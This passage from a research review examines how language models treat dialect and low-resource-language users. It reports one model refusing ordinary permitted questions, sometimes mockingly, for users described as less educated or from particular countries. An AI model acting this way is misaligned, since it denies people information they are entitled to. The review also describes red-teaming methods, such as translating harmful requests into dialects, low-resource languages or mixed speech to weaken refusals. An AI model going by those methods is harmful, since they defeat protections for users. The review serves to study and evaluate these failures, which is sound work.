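The paired problems may not be equally clear, because a rewrite can obscure a condition that the answer depends on. Elle used a text-comparison model to confirm that paired texts in two other collections have the same meaning, but did not apply this check to the reasoning problems. A few unclear rewrites could account for some of a 3-point gap.

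### Conversations with AAE speakers

Converted text can't show what happens when AAE speakers write for themselves. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people to use a customer-service agent, built on GPT-4o, that could look up and change orders in an imaginary shop. Each participant had four tasks, such as exchanging a keyboard for a similar one with clicky switches. A task counted as successful only if the agent made exactly the right changes and gave the customer all the required information.

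The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English (SAE) and 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American English (AAE). Adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, the odds of success were about 1.8 times as high for SAE speakers as for AAE speakers. The gap grew from 8 percentage points among people under 35 to 19 among those aged 55 or over, though the oldest AAE group had only 22 members. Success rates for young participants in India, Kenya and Nigeria fell between those for young SAE and AAE speakers, and the differences between countries were not significant.

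Dialect may not explain the difference. By design, all the SAE speakers were White and all the AAE speakers were Black. Participants described their own everyday English, and nobody measured how much AAE they typed. Someone who speaks AAE at home may well write to a shop in SAE, especially after reading instructions in SAE. The two groups wrote messages of almost equal length and took about the same number of turns.

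The researchers read 45 failed conversations with human participants and attributed 62% of the failures to the user and 24% to the agent. Users might, for example, have misunderstood the task or skipped part of it. The researchers don't break these figures down by dialect. The agent acted on wrong details, such as the wrong item, more often with AAE speakers (39% of tasks, compared with 25%), but either the user or the agent could have introduced those errors.

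The study gives firmer evidence about testing. Developers usually test such agents on customers simulated by another language model. Success rates with simulated customers differed from those with real customers by an average of 20.3 percentage points for AAE speakers and 11.7 for SAE speakers. A developer who relied on simulation would therefore have misjudged how well the agent served AAE speakers by a wider margin than for SAE speakers.

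### Refusing people because of who they say they are

Some users may get no answer at all. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put a short description of the user before 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. They varied the user's education, English proficiency and country but kept the questions the same.

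Claude 3 Opus refused almost 11% of questions from less educated users who were not native English speakers, compared with 3.6% when it had no description of the user. The other two models, GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B, refused these users no more often than anyone else. The researchers judged 44% of Claude's refusals to less educated users condescending or mocking, compared with under 1% for highly educated users. In one reply, Claude declined a question because it seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". Claude also refused to answer questions about anatomy, women's health and nuclear power for less educated users from Iran or Russia, although it answered the same questions for others.

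Poole-Dayan and colleagues suspect that human feedback trained the model to withhold information rather than risk misleading users. This is plausible, because an annotator might well reward caution towards a user who seems unable to check the answer. But they didn't examine any training data, and two of their three models didn't behave this way. They also acknowledge that a language model wrote many of the user descriptions and that these lean on stereotypes, which may have exaggerated the effect. The experiment tested how a 2024 model responds to what users say about themselves, so it can't show how a model treats people who simply write in dialect.

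### Does dialect make refusals disappear?

Haq and Saldías (2026) report in *Dialect vs Demographics* that stating a Black identity raised refusals, while an instruction in dialect cut them to near zero, which they call a "dialect jailbreak". The finding about identity holds up much better than the one about dialect.

They gave two small open models 2,219 openings of Wikipedia sentences, such as "Anarchism in Algeria mainly concerns the history of", and asked for a one-sentence response. In three versions of the prompt, the user began with a self-description in SAE, such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive". In the other three, the user gave no self-description and wrote the instruction in SAE, AAE or Singlish. Qwen3-VL 8B never refused, so all the refusals come from Gemma 3 12B. The table shows Gemma's results for 2,201 prompts per version.

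| Version | Counted as refusals | Outright refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Black self-description | 28.9% | 7 prompts |
| White self-description | 20.7% | 15 prompts |
| Singaporean self-description | 18.8% | 6 prompts |
| AAE instruction | 5.4% | 3 prompts |
| SAE instruction | 4.5% | 5 prompts |
| Singlish instruction | 0.8% | 2 prompts |

The refusal rate for AAE is far below that for the Black self-description, but so is the rate for plain SAE, so leaving out the self-description is enough to explain the drop. If AAE had any effect of its own, it raised refusals by about one point. The statistical analysis obscures this because it groups the plain SAE instruction with AAE and Singlish as "implicit dialect".

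Singlish produced fewer refusals than SAE, but Haq and Saldías wrote only one instruction in each dialect, and the instructions differ in more than dialect. The Singlish one uses the word "answer" where the SAE one uses "response". The AAE one opens with "Yo", has "wif" for "with" and contains the garbled phrase "hit with a me a quick lil'". Any of these details could affect the result. A dozen instructions in each variety, including SAE, would show how much refusals vary with wording alone. The Wikipedia text stayed in standard English, so the test is also weak evidence about users who write a whole question in dialect.

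The word "refusal" is misleading too. About 98% of the responses counted as refusals were requests for clarification, such as asking for the full prompt, which is a reasonable response to half a sentence. Only 38 of the 13,206 responses were outright refusals. Haq and Saldías count the requests for clarification because they make the user do extra work, and because Gemma completed the same fragments for other users. This is a fair argument when comparing the Black and White self-descriptions, which differ by one word but had refusal counts 182 apart. It doesn't support the idea that dialect disables a model's safety training.

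No version described the user as a sales executive without mentioning race, so most of the rise from 4.5% to about 20% could come from including any self-description rather than from mentioning race.

### Better access or weaker protection

If a model did refuse less often in dialect, whether this was good for dialect speakers would depend on which requests it refused less. Suppose it refuses 5% of harmless requests and 90% of dangerous ones in SAE. If the figures in AAE were 1% and 90%, AAE speakers would have better service. If they were 1% and 60%, the model would refuse both kinds less often, giving AAE speakers better access but weaker protection. Telling these cases apart requires tests with dangerous requests in dialect as well as harmless ones, because the two cases differ only in how often the model refuses dangerous requests.

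A model that refuses less can still serve people worse. In Elle's test, the models got more AAE problems wrong, and a question about what the user meant might have been more helpful than a confident wrong answer. The Rufus auditors counted requests for clarification as poor service, which is right when the answer is on the page but less clearly right when the chatbot has misunderstood.

Haq and Saldías also see a loss of protection in the tone of the answers. They used a classifier to estimate how negatively each answer portrayed its subject, on a scale from 0 to 1. Answers were more negative by 0.006 for AAE and 0.016 for Singlish than for the plain SAE instruction, differences that few readers would notice. They quote an answer that a former congressman was "convicted of corruption charges" as an example of bluntness in dialect, but in their own list of responses, that answer appears under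 the plain SAE instruction. If a politician did go to prison, stating this directly may also be more useful than giving a vaguer answer.

### Stated identity, dialect and spelling

A model can react to what users say about themselves, to their dialect, or to their spelling, and a remedy for one reaction may have no effect on the others. The studies differ in which of these reactions they can separate.

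| Study | Stated identity | Dialect | Spelling and formality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hofmann and colleagues | Race, in separate prompts | AAE tweets | Partly separated |
| *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* | Dialect labels only | AAE tweets | Mixed with dialect |
| *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* | None | Five dialects | Varied separately |
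| Elle | None | AAE problems | Random damage to SAE |
| Seshadri and colleagues | Not given to the agent | Self-reported, tied to race | Not measured |
| Poole-Dayan and colleagues | Education, English, country | Not tested | Not tested |
| Haq and Saldías | Race | One instruction per dialect | Mixed with dialect |

The best evidence for an effect of stated identity comes from changing one word, "White" to "Black". The best evidence for an effect of dialect comes from omitting "is" in the Rufus audit, because leaving out a word involves no odd spelling. Elle's comparison of African American English with randomly damaged text also suggests that the dialect causes difficulties beyond those of messy text.

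Typos can make those difficulties worse. Rufus did worst when a question combined a minority dialect with typos, although when the dialect and SAE versions both had typos, only Singaporean English produced significantly more wrong answers than SAE. Dialect and misspelling also overlap. People who write "feelin" or "wif" may be spelling a word the way they say it, and correcting those spellings would remove some of the dialect.

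In everyday use, a model may receive several of these signals together. Some chatbots store facts about a user from earlier conversations, so a user who once mentioned being Black and now writes in AAE gives the model both a stated identity and a dialect. None of these studies tested that combination.

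## Harmful requests in dialects and mixed language

Arabic is the best test of whether a model protects people less when they write in dialect, because most Arabic safety data is in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA), while people mostly chat and text in the spoken varieties. If refusals learned in MSA don't carry over, models should comply with more harmful requests in Egyptian or Moroccan Arabic. The comparison is also easier to interpret than the American one, because the same person may write MSA at work and Egyptian at home, whereas researchers struggle to separate the effect of AAE from that of race.

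### The same request in six varieties

In *SalamahBench*, Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) collected 8,270 harmful prompts in Modern Standard Arabic, had people confirm that each was harmful, and used a language model to translate them into Egyptian, Syrian, Saudi, Lebanese and Moroccan Arabic. They gave the originals and translations, 49,620 prompts in all, to three models built for Arabic: ALLaM 2, Fanar 2 and Karnak 1. The classifier Qwen3Guard labelled each response safe, controversial or unsafe, and the researchers counted controversial responses as unsafe.

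Their main measure is a subtraction:

Dialect Shift = unsafe-response rate in the dialect − unsafe-response rate in MSA

Each rate is the plain average across eleven categories of harm, such as violent crime, privacy and self-harm. Karnak's rate was 26.6% in Lebanese and 21.5% in MSA, so its Dialect Shift for Lebanese was +5.1 percentage points. The table gives the rates in per cent and the average shift across the five dialects in points.

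| Model | MSA | Saudi | Moroccan | Syrian | Lebanese | Egyptian | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 2 | 7.4 | 6.2 | 8.3 | 6.6 | 6.4 | 5.8 | −0.8 |
| Fanar 2 | 11.4 | 12.9 | 12.5 | 12.7 | 13.6 | 12.9 | +1.5 |
| Karnak 1 | 21.5 | 24.1 | 25.9 | 25.7 | 26.6 | 24.8 | +3.9 |

Karnak was clearly less safe in every dialect. Fanar's average shift was small but probably real (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.6 points). ALLaM's interval was −1.7 to +0.1 points, so its true shift may be zero.

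Averaging by category gives small categories as much weight as large ones. Intellectual property has only 166 of the 8,270 prompts but counts for an eleventh of each overall rate. ALLaM's rate in that category rose from 22.9% in MSA to 40.4% in Moroccan. Without that category, ALLaM's overall rate would have fallen by about 0.8 points from MSA to Moroccan instead of rising by 0.9.

The average can also hide a serious change in one type of request. On requests about weapons of mass destruction, Karnak's unsafe-response rate rose from 42.9% in MSA to between 50.2% and 59.3% in the dialects, although its overall shift was only 3.9 points. ALLaM's rate on the same requests fell from 19.5% in MSA to an average of 11.4% in the dialects.

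Abdelnasser and colleagues also tested Qwen 3.8 27B, a general multilingual model. Its unsafe-response rate, averaged across categories, was 1.3% in MSA and between 3.4% and 5.9% in the dialects, an increase of 2.0 to 4.6 points. Much of the increase came from intellectual property, where the rate rose from 3.0% to between 17.5% and 33.1%. Across all prompts, Qwen's rate roughly doubled, from 1.4% in MSA to between 2.5% and 3.6% in the dialects, but it still gave far fewer unsafe responses than Karnak did in any variety.

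### How far the classifiers disagreed

The researchers ran two other safety classifiers on the same responses and got very different results. The first three columns of figures each show the share of a model's responses, across all six varieties, that one classifier counted as unsafe. For the last column, people labelled 1,440 responses.

| Classifier | ALLaM 2 | Fanar 2 | Karnak 1 | Unsafe responses it caught |
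|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 4.4% | 9.2% | 19.8% | 89% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 1.5% | 2.7% | 8.8% | 23% |
| PolyGuard | 2.0% | 1.7% | 0.8% | 7% |

PolyGuard ranked Karnak as the safest model but missed 93% of the responses that people considered unsafe, so its ranking is unreliable. A majority vote of the three classifiers caught only 28.5% of them, because two poor classifiers can outvote a good one. Qwen3Guard is the obvious choice, but people had labeled about a fifth of the responses it flagged in this sample as safe, so a shift of a point or two should be interpreted with caution.

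A classifier that reads dialect badly could create a false Dialect Shift, but that probably didn't happen here. Five sixths of the prompts in the hand-labelled sample were in dialect, yet 1,418 of the 1,440 responses were in MSA, so the classifiers were nearly always reading the standard. (An Egyptian who writes to these models in Egyptian can therefore expect a reply in the formal language, whether or not they want one.)

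The translations are a bigger worry. Gemini 3.5 Flash produced the dialect versions and revised its own drafts. Native speakers rated 120 of the Egyptian prompts 4.99 out of 5 for preserving the meaning and 4.59 for authenticity, but the other four dialects had not yet been checked by native speakers. Some of the source prompts came from people writing in their own varieties. The researchers converted those prompts to MSA before translating them back into dialect, which loses the original wording. If the translations stay too close to MSA, the measured shifts will be too small.

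SalamahBench also contains only harmful prompts, so it can't show whether Karnak refuses fewer harmless requests in dialect too.

### Prompts written by native speakers

For *ArabicDialectSafety*, Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues (2026) had native speakers write, rather than translate, 24,051 prompts in Modern Standard Arabic and in Syrian, Egyptian, Algerian, Palestinian and Moroccan Arabic. They tested seven models on 500 of the harmful prompts. Unsafe-response rates ranged from 0.2% for Qwen 3.6 Plus to 4.6% for GPT-4o mini, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.6%.

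These rates are low, but they don't show whether dialect has an effect, because the researchers report one figure per model for all varieties combined. Nearly half of the collection is also in MSA.

The rates are probably also too low, because GPT-5.2 judged the responses and most of its errors were calling unsafe responses safe. A person who relabelled 242 of the responses agreed with it 77.7% of the time, which is only moderate agreement (Cohen's kappa of 0.44). The two disagreed on about 54 responses, nearly as many as the 60 that GPT-5.2 marked unsafe among all 3,500.

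Fanar's second version gave unsafe responses to 1.0% of these prompts and 9.2% of those in SalamahBench. The two tests used different prompts and judges, and only one counted controversial responses as unsafe. An unsafe-response rate therefore means little without a description of how it was measured.

Zaghouani and colleagues also trained classifiers to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, as filters around chatbots often do. Their best classifier was right 96% to 99% of the time in five varieties but only 87% in Moroccan. The collection has more Moroccan prompts than Egyptian, Algerian or Palestinian ones, so a shortage of Moroccan training examples doesn't explain the gap.

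The classifier's weakness in Moroccan Arabic is probably real, even though the Moroccan test may have been harder. All the harmless Egyptian prompts belong to the adult-content category, which the classifier recognises easily, while the harmless Moroccan ones concern self-harm, violence and harassment. But MSA and Syrian also have many harmless prompts on those difficult subjects, and the classifier was right 98% of the time in MSA and 97% in Syrian. The researchers suspect that the underlying language model was pretrained on too little Moroccan Arabic.

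### Singlish and African American English

Tests on Singlish found larger gaps, though mostly in small and older models. Hu, Hee and colleagues (2025), in *Toxicity Red-Teaming*, gave six models hateful statements in English and Singlish. When the models only had to reply, an average of 0.6% of their replies were hateful in English and 2.1% in Singlish. When asked to turn the statement into an engaging social media post, they produced hateful posts 11% of the time in English and 43% in Singlish. The increase ranged from 7 percentage points for SEA-LION to 50 for SeaLLM, both built for Southeast Asia.

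Dialect may explain only part of the gap. The English and Singlish statements don't appear to be exact pairs, and the Singlish ones include local slurs that a model may not know. The same insult written in standard English, with the local slur kept, might get a similar result.

Filters also have trouble with Singapore's languages. *Lost in Localization* (2025) tested 13 moderation systems on a benchmark called RabakBench and found that performance varied widely across the local forms of English, Chinese, Malay and Tamil. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) points out that RabakBench's prompts come from online forums, where people talk to each other rather than to a chatbot. *Safe at the Margins* (2025) is more useful for studying refusal because its 12,500 safe and 12,500 unsafe Singlish prompts can measure both over-refusal and protection.

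The closest evidence on AAE comes from filters for image generators. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, had GPT-5.4 rewrite 4,616 image requests, about half of them harmless, in five English dialects. One filter flagged 15.6% of the harmless requests in SAE and 32.4% in AAE. Its toxicity score for a request for a photograph of an unmade bed was 0.07 in SAE and 0.69 in AAE.

By contrast, OpenAI's moderation tool caught fewer of the harmful requests in AAE (26.9%) than in SAE (30.0%). A third filter caught 15 percentage points more of the harmful requests in AAE than in SAE. Kim and colleagues call this over-flagging, although filters are meant to flag harmful requests. The third filter also flagged about 4 percentage points more of the harmless requests in AAE. An AAE speaker could therefore face more false alarms or weaker protection, depending on which filter a company uses.

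Random typos did not have the same effect as dialect, even when they changed the text's internal representation by the same amount. The researchers then retrained the first filter on equal amounts of SAE and each dialect, without changing the total amount of data. This removed the gap, so the problem, at least for this filter, was a lack of dialect examples. The fix needed no annotators with different values, because each dialect version kept the safety label of its SAE original.

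### Mixing languages in one sentence

Many people switch languages mid-sentence, and safety training may not prepare a model for it. In *SpeechJBB*, Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani (2026) tested nine models that accept speech. They translated 100 harmful requests from English into French, German, Italian and Spanish, made versions mixing each pair of these five languages, and converted them all to synthetic speech. Native speakers checked the results.

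| Language of the request | Refused | Off-topic answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One language | 81.5% | 2.0% | 16.4% |
| English and another language | 79.3% | 3.7% | 17.0% |
| Two languages other than English | 69.8% | 9.3% | 20.9% |

Mixing in English made little difference. Mixes without English lowered refusals by nearly 12 points, but off-topic answers accounted for about 7 of those points and harmful answers for fewer than 5. Part of the drop may come from the absence of English rather than from the mixing, because the single-language figure includes English, in which the models were usually safest.

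Ceccatelli and colleagues argue that misunderstanding can't explain the extra harmful answers, since a model has to understand a request to answer it harmfully. That is mostly right, although a model could understand what a request is about and still miss the intent behind it. The models did understand less overall, answering 70.9% of harmless requests written in a single language and 55.7% of those in mixes without English.

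The effect of mixing languages varied widely between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of harmful answers rose from 2.7% for single-language requests to 7.9% for mixes without English. The rate for SALMoNN, an open model, fell from 24.8% to 10.7%, but SALMoNN also refused 62% of harmless single-language requests, so its refusals are weak evidence of good judgement.

*TukaBench* (2026) found a similar split after mixing English into harmful requests in African languages. The models gave fewer off-topic answers, presumably because they understood more. Some gave harmful answers more often, while others gave them just as often or less often. Understanding a harmful request better makes a model safer only if it also recognises that it should refuse.

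Nigerian Pidgin, a creole that draws heavily on English, raises the same issue. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026), native speakers scored six models' responses separately for comprehension and harm. Among responses that engaged with a harmful request, the highest rate of harmful content for any model was 63% in English and 50% in Pidgin, so English was not always safer.

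Larger effects appear in weaker models. *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations* (2025) reports that mixing languages raised unsafe-response rates from 36.6% to 68.7% in a small Phi model and from 74.8% to 84.1% in Llama 3.1 8B. Llama's rate was 93.1% for mixes with Hindi. But Llama had already answered about three quarters of these requests harmfully in plain English, and its rate on ArabicDialectSafety was only 2.0%. The choice of requests and judge evidently affects the result far more than the mixing does.

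There is less evidence on Hinglish, the everyday mixture of Hindi and English, and most of it concerns recognising harm. *Indi-RomCoM* (2026) mixed English with Hindi and other Indian languages in Latin letters, as people often type them. Most models scored below 50% at identifying toxic text, and several small ones replied in English almost every time. *Safety Alignment Illusion* (2026) found that open models showed less stereotyping in Hinglish than in Hindi or English alone. The paper's explanation is that the models have seen little Hinglish and its spelling varies, so they may fail to recognise the stereotypes.

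Filters can also miss harmful requests in mixed language. In *Going PLACES* (2026), a filter called ShieldGemma marked 2.13% of image requests safe in their original mixed language but unsafe in English translation. The filter flagged fewer than 10% of requests in either form, so when the language was mixed, it missed more than a fifth of the requests it flagged in English.

### How large the dialect effect is

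For Arabic, the best current estimate is that dialect raises the rate of unsafe responses by a few percentage points at most on average. Across the four models given the paired test, results ranged from no clear change to about 4 more unsafe responses per 100 harmful requests. This effect is far smaller than the near-disappearance of refusals that Haq and Saldías attribute to dialect. The choice of model matters more than dialect. In Modern Standard Arabic alone, Karnak's unsafe-response rate was 14 points above ALLaM's, nearly three times the largest shift in any dialect.

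Even with averages of this size, the gap on one kind of request can be 15 points or more, as it is for Karnak on weapons and Qwen on intellectual property. A developer who tests only in MSA, or looks only at the overall rate, would miss these gaps.

ALLaM's result also suggests that safety data in the standard variety doesn't inevitably produce a dialect gap. It is unknown why ALLaM avoided one and Karnak didn't, because the comparison didn't vary the models' training data. Karnak's developers may have used less safety data of any kind, which would fit its high rate in MSA, or ALLaM may have been trained on more dialect before safety training. Either explanation could hold even if the two models' annotators had the same values.

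## Refusal across languages, and why it weakens

In the Arabic tests, switching from the standard language to a dialect usually changed the unsafe-response rate by a few percentage points, but a model's refusal rate can fall by more than 90 points between English and a low-resource language such as Somali. In 2023, researchers found that translating harmful requests into low-resource languages could defeat GPT-4's refusals, according to *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a review of 50 studies by Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026). Developers still treat the problem as unsolved. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in its brief *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that safety training can degrade outside English, particularly in low-resource and mixed languages.

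As with requests in mixed languages, though, fewer refusals don't always mean more harmful answers. A model that handles Somali poorly may answer a dangerous request with nonsense.

### Ten languages, two models

Government AI safety institutes and similar offices from eight countries and the European Union jointly ran the broadest official test, described in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026). They gave prompts in English and nine other languages to two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, both now old. People then judged whether each answer was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant. On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's (the institutes don't say which is which). Every language came within roughly 10 to 15% of the English result.

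English wasn't always the safest language. On requests for private information, it scored about 8 points below the best other language with one model and 14 points below with the other. Results were weakest on prompts that tried to override the model's instructions. In each of Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to these prompts only about half the time, even though Japanese and Korean are not short of text. In Swahili, the two models' results differed by up to 31 points within a single category of harm, so a Swahili speaker's protection depended heavily on which model they used.

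### Refusal, harm and nonsense in Somali

*SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) tested four small open models on 100 harmful prompts in English and the same 100 in Somali, which has 15 to 20 million native speakers. To separate harmful answers from nonsense, it labeled each response as refused, complied or unclear, where "unclear" covers text that is incoherent, off-topic or in the wrong language.

| Model | Refused, English | Complied, English | Refused, Somali | Complied, Somali | Unclear, Somali |
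|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 0 | 7 | 12 | 81 |
| Aya 23 8B | 83 | 17 | 5 | 4 | 91 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 96 | 4 | 25 | 4 | 71 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100 | 0 | 60 | 10 | 30 |

Across the four models, refusals fell from 379 to 97 out of 400 in Somali, but harmful answers rose only from 21 to 30. When Dahir read those 30 answers, only nine were coherent Somali, and all nine came from Gemma. The models had mostly failed to write usable Somali, so the drop in refusals alone would overstate the loss of safety.

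Nonsense answers offer protection only until a model learns the language. Gemma, the best of the four models at Somali, was also the only one to produce fluent harmful answers. It still refused 60 of the 70 prompts it responded to intelligibly, so its safety training had partly carried over. Llama refused only 7 of 19 such prompts.

Dahir also gave the models 50 harmless Somali prompts. Gemma answered 32% of them helpfully, and none of the others answered more than 2% helpfully. Aya refused 34% of the harmless prompts but only 5% of the harmful ones, so something other than harm evidently triggered its refusals in Somali.

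These percentages describe small models from 2024, three of which ran in a compressed form that may impair their Somali more than their English. Dahir translated the prompts, checked the automatic labels and supplied those the judging model declined to give, so no second Somali speaker has confirmed the results. These problems could explain the difference between 21 and 30 harmful answers, but the difference between 379 and 97 refusals is far too large for them to explain.

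### Newer models in ten African languages

Current models show the same link between language skill and safety. *AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on safe and unsafe prompts in ten languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Wolof and Zulu, and on English versions of the same prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol scored the answers from 0 to 100 for how well they handled risk and for the quality of their language.

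| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 36.0 | 78.0 | 16.4 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

The safety gap between English and the African languages is 2 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 44 for Llama, which could hardly write the African languages at all. The judge came from the same company as Luna, the winning model, and may have favoured it. But that would raise Luna's scores in both English and the African languages, so it would not by itself explain the small gap.

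Azime and colleagues use the term "incidental non-assistance" for a common failure in which a model doesn't help with a harmful request only because its answer is broken or incomplete. If a test counted every unhelpful answer as safe, a model with worse Hausa would score as safer.

### Refusing harmless requests

A model might also refuse a harmless question asked in a low-resource language, though this is rare for medical questions. *HealMed* (2026), a benchmark that 23 physicians and medical experts helped build and check, counts outright refusals among 400 open-ended answers per language. GPT-4o refused 6 questions in Swahili, 8 in Zulu and none in English. Three newer models, GPT-5.4, o4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, refused none in Swahili or Zulu.

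Poor answers were a much bigger problem than refusals. An AI judge scored ten models' answers from 1 to 5, and the share scoring below 3 rose from 10.3% in English to 47.2% in Swahili and 59.7% in Zulu. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash did as well in the lower-resource languages as in the others, so the decline came from the open and specialised medical models. A Zulu speaker using one of those models would seldom be refused but would often get a poor answer.

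The filters that companies place around chatbots both miss harmful text and flag harmless text. Azime and colleagues tested several on African-language prompts, half of them safe and half unsafe. Nearly half of the filters had an F1 score of about 53 or less. F1 combines both kinds of mistake into one number, where 100 is perfect and a coin toss would get about 50 on this set. Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to let harmful prompts through, while most of the others tended to flag harmless ones. Kim and colleagues found a similar split among the filters they tested on AAE.

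### Translated prompts and local ones

Most multilingual benchmarks are translated from English prompts, which makes languages easy to compare, but translating the prompts can make them poor tests. The joint test included Japanese questions about named people. When a Telugu version asked whether a man in Yokohama was somebody's biological parent, the model gave a rambling answer about film stars and a village in the United States. It's hard to tell from such an answer how well the model protects privacy.

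*HealMed* shows how much translation quality can affect scores, because it includes both machine translations and versions corrected by medical experts. On multiple-choice and similar questions, the corrections changed scores by an average of 3.8 points in Swahili, 4.9 in Thai and 5.8 in Zulu, sometimes raising them and sometimes lowering them. On open-ended questions, the corrected versions usually scored slightly lower. The team suspects that the AI judge was more familiar with the literal wording of machine translation. The experts had rated the machine translations above 4.7 out of 5 on average, so a high translation rating doesn't guarantee that scores are accurate to within a few points.

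Translated benchmarks also leave out dangers that English speakers don't face. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a study in which an OpenAI model, answering in Hausa, recommended toxic local products as safe for people. English lists of harmful prompts are unlikely to mention those products.

AfriGuard aims to cover local dangers, such as ethnic tensions and poor access to healthcare, but local people didn't write its prompts. Grok 3 generated the scenarios and prompts in English, native speakers of each language checked them, and other reviewers corrected a machine translation. Azime and colleagues chose Grok partly because other models refused to write about sensitive subjects. They also wanted to spare annotators from dwelling on disturbing material. The prompts are about Nigeria or Ethiopia, but an American model generated their subjects and original English wording.

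Each scenario has two safe and two unsafe prompts, so a model can't do well by refusing everything that mentions an election or an ethnic group.

### Whose definition of harm?

Someone also has to decide what an unsafe answer is. AfriGuard's definition combines existing lists, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies, with advice from two experts on AI governance in Africa. Three native speakers then labelled each prompt safe or unsafe. The models did worst on "systemic risk" and "ethical risk", which the researchers connect with concerns raised in African policy papers. The models may overlook African concerns, or these categories may just be vaguer than others, such as fraud.

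Kenya had a more limited role in the joint test. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that Kenyan experts labelled the Swahili answers and wrote the analysis of them, but did not choose the models or define the measures. The participants discussed the categories of harm together, and Singapore's institute wrote the annotation guide. Swahili speakers therefore judged answers against rules they had less influence over.

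Even within one language, the right answer can depend on where the speakers live. Canada's institute translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese and judged the answers by the law and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. An AI judge that ignores where the speakers live would misjudge some of these answers.

### Judges that miss the harm

An AI judge's verdicts differed from those of the institutes' own annotators on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. In Japanese, the judge's error rate was larger than the difference between languages that the test was meant to measure. The published safety results therefore use the human verdicts, although most languages had few annotators.

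The judge's most common mistake was to accept an answer that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. In one case, a user had a lock of a named man's hair and asked whether it would work for a DNA test. The model explained what kind of hair was needed and how to store it, and suggested consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted the answer because it was factual and contained a warning, but the human annotator thought it encouraged the user to go ahead. People could reasonably disagree about this case, and a developer could settle it with a clearer rule in any language.

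Refusals are also harder to count when they are indirect. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, the models tended to avoid a flat "no", which the annotators attributed to politeness. In Cantonese, a model might advise the user not to do something, or describe a legal alternative without mentioning the request. A program that searches for "I can't help with that" would miss these refusals.

The number of labels available to a judge can matter more than the judge's accuracy. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, report that Llama 3.1 8B complied with 82.9% of harmful prompts in Yoruba. Dahir tested the same model in Somali and counted 12% compliance and 81% nonsense. The languages differ, but Wang and colleagues also translated every answer into English and had a classifier label it "refused" or "complied". A classifier with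 only those two labels will probably count much of the nonsense as compliance.

### Looking inside the models

Counting answers can't show whether a model fails to recognise a harmful request or recognises it and responds anyway. Researchers have therefore looked at the long lists of numbers that represent a prompt at each stage of the model's processing. They average these numbers over many harmful prompts and subtract the average for harmless ones. This gives a direction in the model's internal space, and they can score any new prompt by how far it lies along that direction. In English, the model usually refuses prompts with high scores.

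Wang and colleagues calculated this direction separately in 14 languages and found the directions nearly parallel. A model doesn't seem to learn refusal from scratch in each language. In one experiment, they strengthened the English direction inside Gemma 2 while it answered in Yoruba, and its compliance with harmful prompts fell from about 58% to 28%.

If the refusal mechanism is shared across languages, something else must explain why it fails in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues propose that harmful and harmless prompts lie closer together outside English, which makes them harder for the model to distinguish. Their measurements only partly support this. On a standard measure of how cleanly two groups separate, Llama scored 0.50 in English, 0.32 in Yoruba and 0.22 in German. By this explanation, Llama should comply with more harmful prompts in German than in Yoruba, but it complied with 3.5%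 in German and 82.9% in Yoruba.

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, extended the same prompts to 23 languages and gave a different explanation. The three small models they tested refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages but only 43.9% in six low-resource ones, including Swahili, Amharic and Khmer. Yet the internal score still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

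Harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower overall, so fewer of them reached the range in which the model refuses. Similarly, a thermometer that reads two degrees low still ranks patients correctly from coolest to hottest, but a nurse who uses the normal cut-off will miss most of the fevers.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict this in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*. They measured how much of the English difference between harmful and harmless prompts survives in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Less than 10% survived in nearly every combination of model and language. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at about 27%.

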